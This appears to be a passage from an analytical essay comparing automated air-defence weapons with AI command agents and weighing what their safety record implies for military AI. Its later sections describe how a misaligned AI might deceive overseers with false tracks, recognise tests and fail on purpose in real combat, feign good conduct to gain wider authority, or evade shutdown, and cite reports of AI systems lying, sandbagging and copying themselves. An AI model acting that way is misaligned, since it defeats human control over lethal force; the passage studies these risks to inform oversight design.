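The table compares three air-defence weapons in automatic mode with Harpy and with the kind of command agent Davidovic describes, if a military connected one to weapons.

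| | Phalanx | Aegis in Auto-Special | Patriot | Harpy | AI command agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Fast objects approaching the ship | Whatever the captain's rule covers | Aircraft and missiles | Radars | Whatever its goal seems to require |
| Area | Bullets fall within 5.5 km | Tens of kilometres or more | Tens of kilometres | Up to 500 km of flight | Wherever its sensors and weapons reach |
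| Duration | 21 seconds of fire per drum | Until the crew switches the rule off | Hours or days | About 2.5 hours | Possibly a whole campaign |
| Friendly traffic | Crew must keep it clear | Often heavy | Heavy in 2003 | Friendly radars could be at risk | Potentially all friendly forces |
| Readable rules | Yes | Yes, and the captain can rewrite them | Yes for engineers, partly for crews | Probably, since it looks for radar signals | No |
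| Ability to stop it | Override, or the drum runs out | Firing key, or abort in flight | Hold fire, or destroy the missile in flight | None after launch | Shutdown, if somebody notices in time |

The predictions about time pressure, nominal control and the aftermath of accidents carry over best to AI, because they describe how commanders and governments behave, and both will face similar incentives whatever software they use. The prediction about gradual widening also carries over, and may be stronger for an AI agent, because a change in its instructions could add new kinds of target.

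The safety record applies much less well to an AI command agent. Phalanx has done limited harm largely because it has a short range and a small ammunition drum, and Aegis's safeguards include captains who can read their own rules and test them against local traffic. A command agent has none of these protections by default. A thousand safe days with Phalanx would therefore be poor evidence that an agent directing several bases is safe, even if both had the same error rate per decision.

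Davidovic concludes that agents of this kind cannot justifiably be used to combine battlefield data or manage lethal operations under foreseeable conditions. One argument is that older systems require a person's input at fixed points, whereas an agent decides when to ask for it. The model must interpret even a written instruction about when to ask. A launcher that rejects any order without a person's authorisation would avoid this problem and preserve human approval of each shot, but the agent would still select the evidence the person uses to decide.

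### Three readings of the precedent

Bode and Watts think air defence has already lowered the standard of human control that governments accept. At least 89 militaries operate air-defence systems, so habits formed in using them can spread widely. Negotiators at the UN could then agree on demanding wording about human control but interpret it to fit whatever armed forces already do.

Work sees the same history as evidence of restraint. The United States limited its autonomous weapons to specific classes of target and restricted where and how long they could search. He also argues that autonomy has made force more accurate. Half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets, while modern guided weapons typically miss by tens of feet or less. He adds that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces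 inflicted in Afghanistan, and that human operators made most of those errors.

The Afghan figure is weaker support than it looks. People made nearly all the targeting decisions there, so they would have made most of the mistakes even if machines were worse at the job. A fair comparison would need the error rates of people and machines on similar targets.

Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the damage from a mistake depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the system keeps failing before somebody corrects it. A person who approves each shot can stop after the first bad one, while a supervisor needs time to notice and react. If nobody can stop the weapon, it may keep failing until it runs out of ammunition, and every weapon with the same fault may fail together. On this view, experience with supervised defence is little evidence of how safe weapons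 would be if nobody could stop them.

In a simplified model, suppose *n* weapons share a fault that takes *t* minutes to correct. If each weapon carries *m* shots and fires *r* wrong shots a minute, the total number of wrong shots is *n* × min(*m*, *rt*).

| Case, with one wrong shot a minute | Weapons | Shots each | Time to correction | Wrong shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Patriot battery, supervised | 1 | 32 | 5 minutes | 5 |
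| The same battery, with nobody able to stop it | 1 | 32 | Never | 32 |
| Ten batteries under one faulty agent, supervised | 10 | 32 | 5 minutes | 50 |
| Fifty loitering munitions | 50 | 1 | Never | 50 |

The *Gettysburg*'s supervisors took roughly five minutes to order a ceasefire. For command agents, the third row is the worrying one, because the total is still large even though supervision helps.

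Work answers part of this well. He describes a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each picks its own target within seconds. Nobody can recall them, and giving each one a human supervisor would take 40 people. But an operator has chosen the group, and the area is normally about 1,500 by 500 feet. LOCAAS would have searched an area more than 2,000 times as large. Being able to recall a weapon therefore matters much more when it searches a large area or searches for a long time.

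Scharre's distinction also exposes a weakness in Work's case. Most of the eight decades of experience Work cites involve torpedoes, missiles and bombs whose targets a person had selected. The anti-ship Tomahawk never saw combat, and LOCAAS never entered service. The record is clean partly because restraint kept it short, so it can't show that wider use would be safe.

Bode and Watts can cite Work's own proposals as an example of the process they describe. He proposes that a machine may complete an attack without further oversight if the attack follows from a deliberate human decision, "as with the use of weapon systems with autonomous functionalities today". This makes existing practice the standard for what is acceptable. Work could reply that nobody could recall an artillery shell either, so the standard for individual steps was never as high as Bode and Watts imply. The comparison holds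 for where a weapon lands, but a gunner had still chosen what to aim at.

Bode and Watts also challenge Scharre's view, because a supervisor who never questions the screen may not correct anything. Scharre's framework still explains why supervision is worth having. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft ten days apart in 2003, and commanders restricted it after each shootdown, so even poor supervisors and slow headquarters limited the number of losses. For AI, Scharre's reading is the most useful of the three because it identifies which conditions must stay the same for past experience to be reassuring. Bode and Watts are the better guide to whether officials will check that those conditions still hold.

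### What the precedent implies for a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. No weapon in the air-defence record was misaligned, because fixed firing rules have no aims. The *Jarrett*'s gun fired at a cloud of chaff, but it did not try to hide the mistake or get around the override. Errors made by fixed rules recur whenever the same conditions do, which helps investigators find them.

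Some recent authors discuss weapons and loss of control over AI together. In his 2026 article for CNAS, Scharre uses the Patriot shootdowns to show what happens when people lose control of even simple automation. He notes that AI systems under test have lied, deliberately underperformed and tried to copy themselves to avoid deletion, and he calls such scheming a new kind of insider threat for militaries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that a sufficiently advanced AI, unlike a traditional weapon with a kill switch, might treat any control mechanism as an obstacle and get around it. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that military ethicists have focused on physical weapons and paid too little attention to loss of control.

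Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that war could make the problem worse because governments under pressure may give AI systems sensitive information, the power to issue commands, and freedom to act without approval. Information helps a misaligned system understand its situation, the power to issue commands lets it act on its aims, and warning signs can go unnoticed when no one has to approve its actions. Kempkey and colleagues think the danger is greatest in fragile states fighting long wars, where governments may use AI to make up for a shortage of officials and officers.

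They also give reasons for doubt. Leaders at war may prefer predictable systems because failure would do so much harm, AI could strengthen weak institutions, and people may keep the power to override it. They call this the most speculative part of their work. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, goes further, arguing that fears of runaway machines distract from a more immediate danger. The paper on military cyber agents acknowledges that nuclear-armed states have also signalled that they want to keep AI out of launch decisions, which suggests that governments can withhold authority from AI where the stakes are highest.

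None of these sources identifies which jobs in an air-defence system would give a misaligned AI the most power. The accidents suggest an answer, but it is an inference from machines that had no aims.

| Job given to the AI | How much it could affect | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Firing within a fixed envelope | Targets within range, until ammunition runs out | Limits on range, sector and ammunition |
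| Supplying tracks and identities | Every decision by people or weapons that rely on them | Independent sensors |
| Setting modes and readiness | Whether a waiting weapon needs approval | A switch that only people can operate |
| Writing the firing rules | Every later track that meets the conditions | People who read and test the rules first |

A misaligned AI with authority to fire a Phalanx could kill people nearby, but it could not use the gun to acquire money, computers or influence over a government. The other jobs look less dangerous because none of them involves firing a weapon, but they have wider effects. In 2003, a false missile track led crews at three sites to believe that an attack was under way, and an order about readiness then caused missiles to launch at a friendly jet. An AI could have caused the same result by controlling only the track. It could also do harm by deleting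 a real track. At Dhahran, the crew could not shoot at a Scud because the computer had filtered it out.

Ordinary testing would offer less protection against a misaligned AI than it does against faults. Error-free trials are informative only if a machine behaves the same way in tests and in war. An AI that could recognise a test might handle a million simulated encounters correctly and fail on purpose in a real one. A good service record has the same limitation, because a misaligned AI might behave well in a narrow role so that commanders would widen it.

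This is a reason to keep some controls outside the software. An AI that controlled only an Aegis ship's software, for example, could not turn the key in the Fire Inhibit Switch, but it could show the officer with the key a false track that looked like a missile. To detect the deception, the officer would need tracks from a source that did not depend on the AI, much as the crew that shot down the Tornado needed to see what other radars were tracking.
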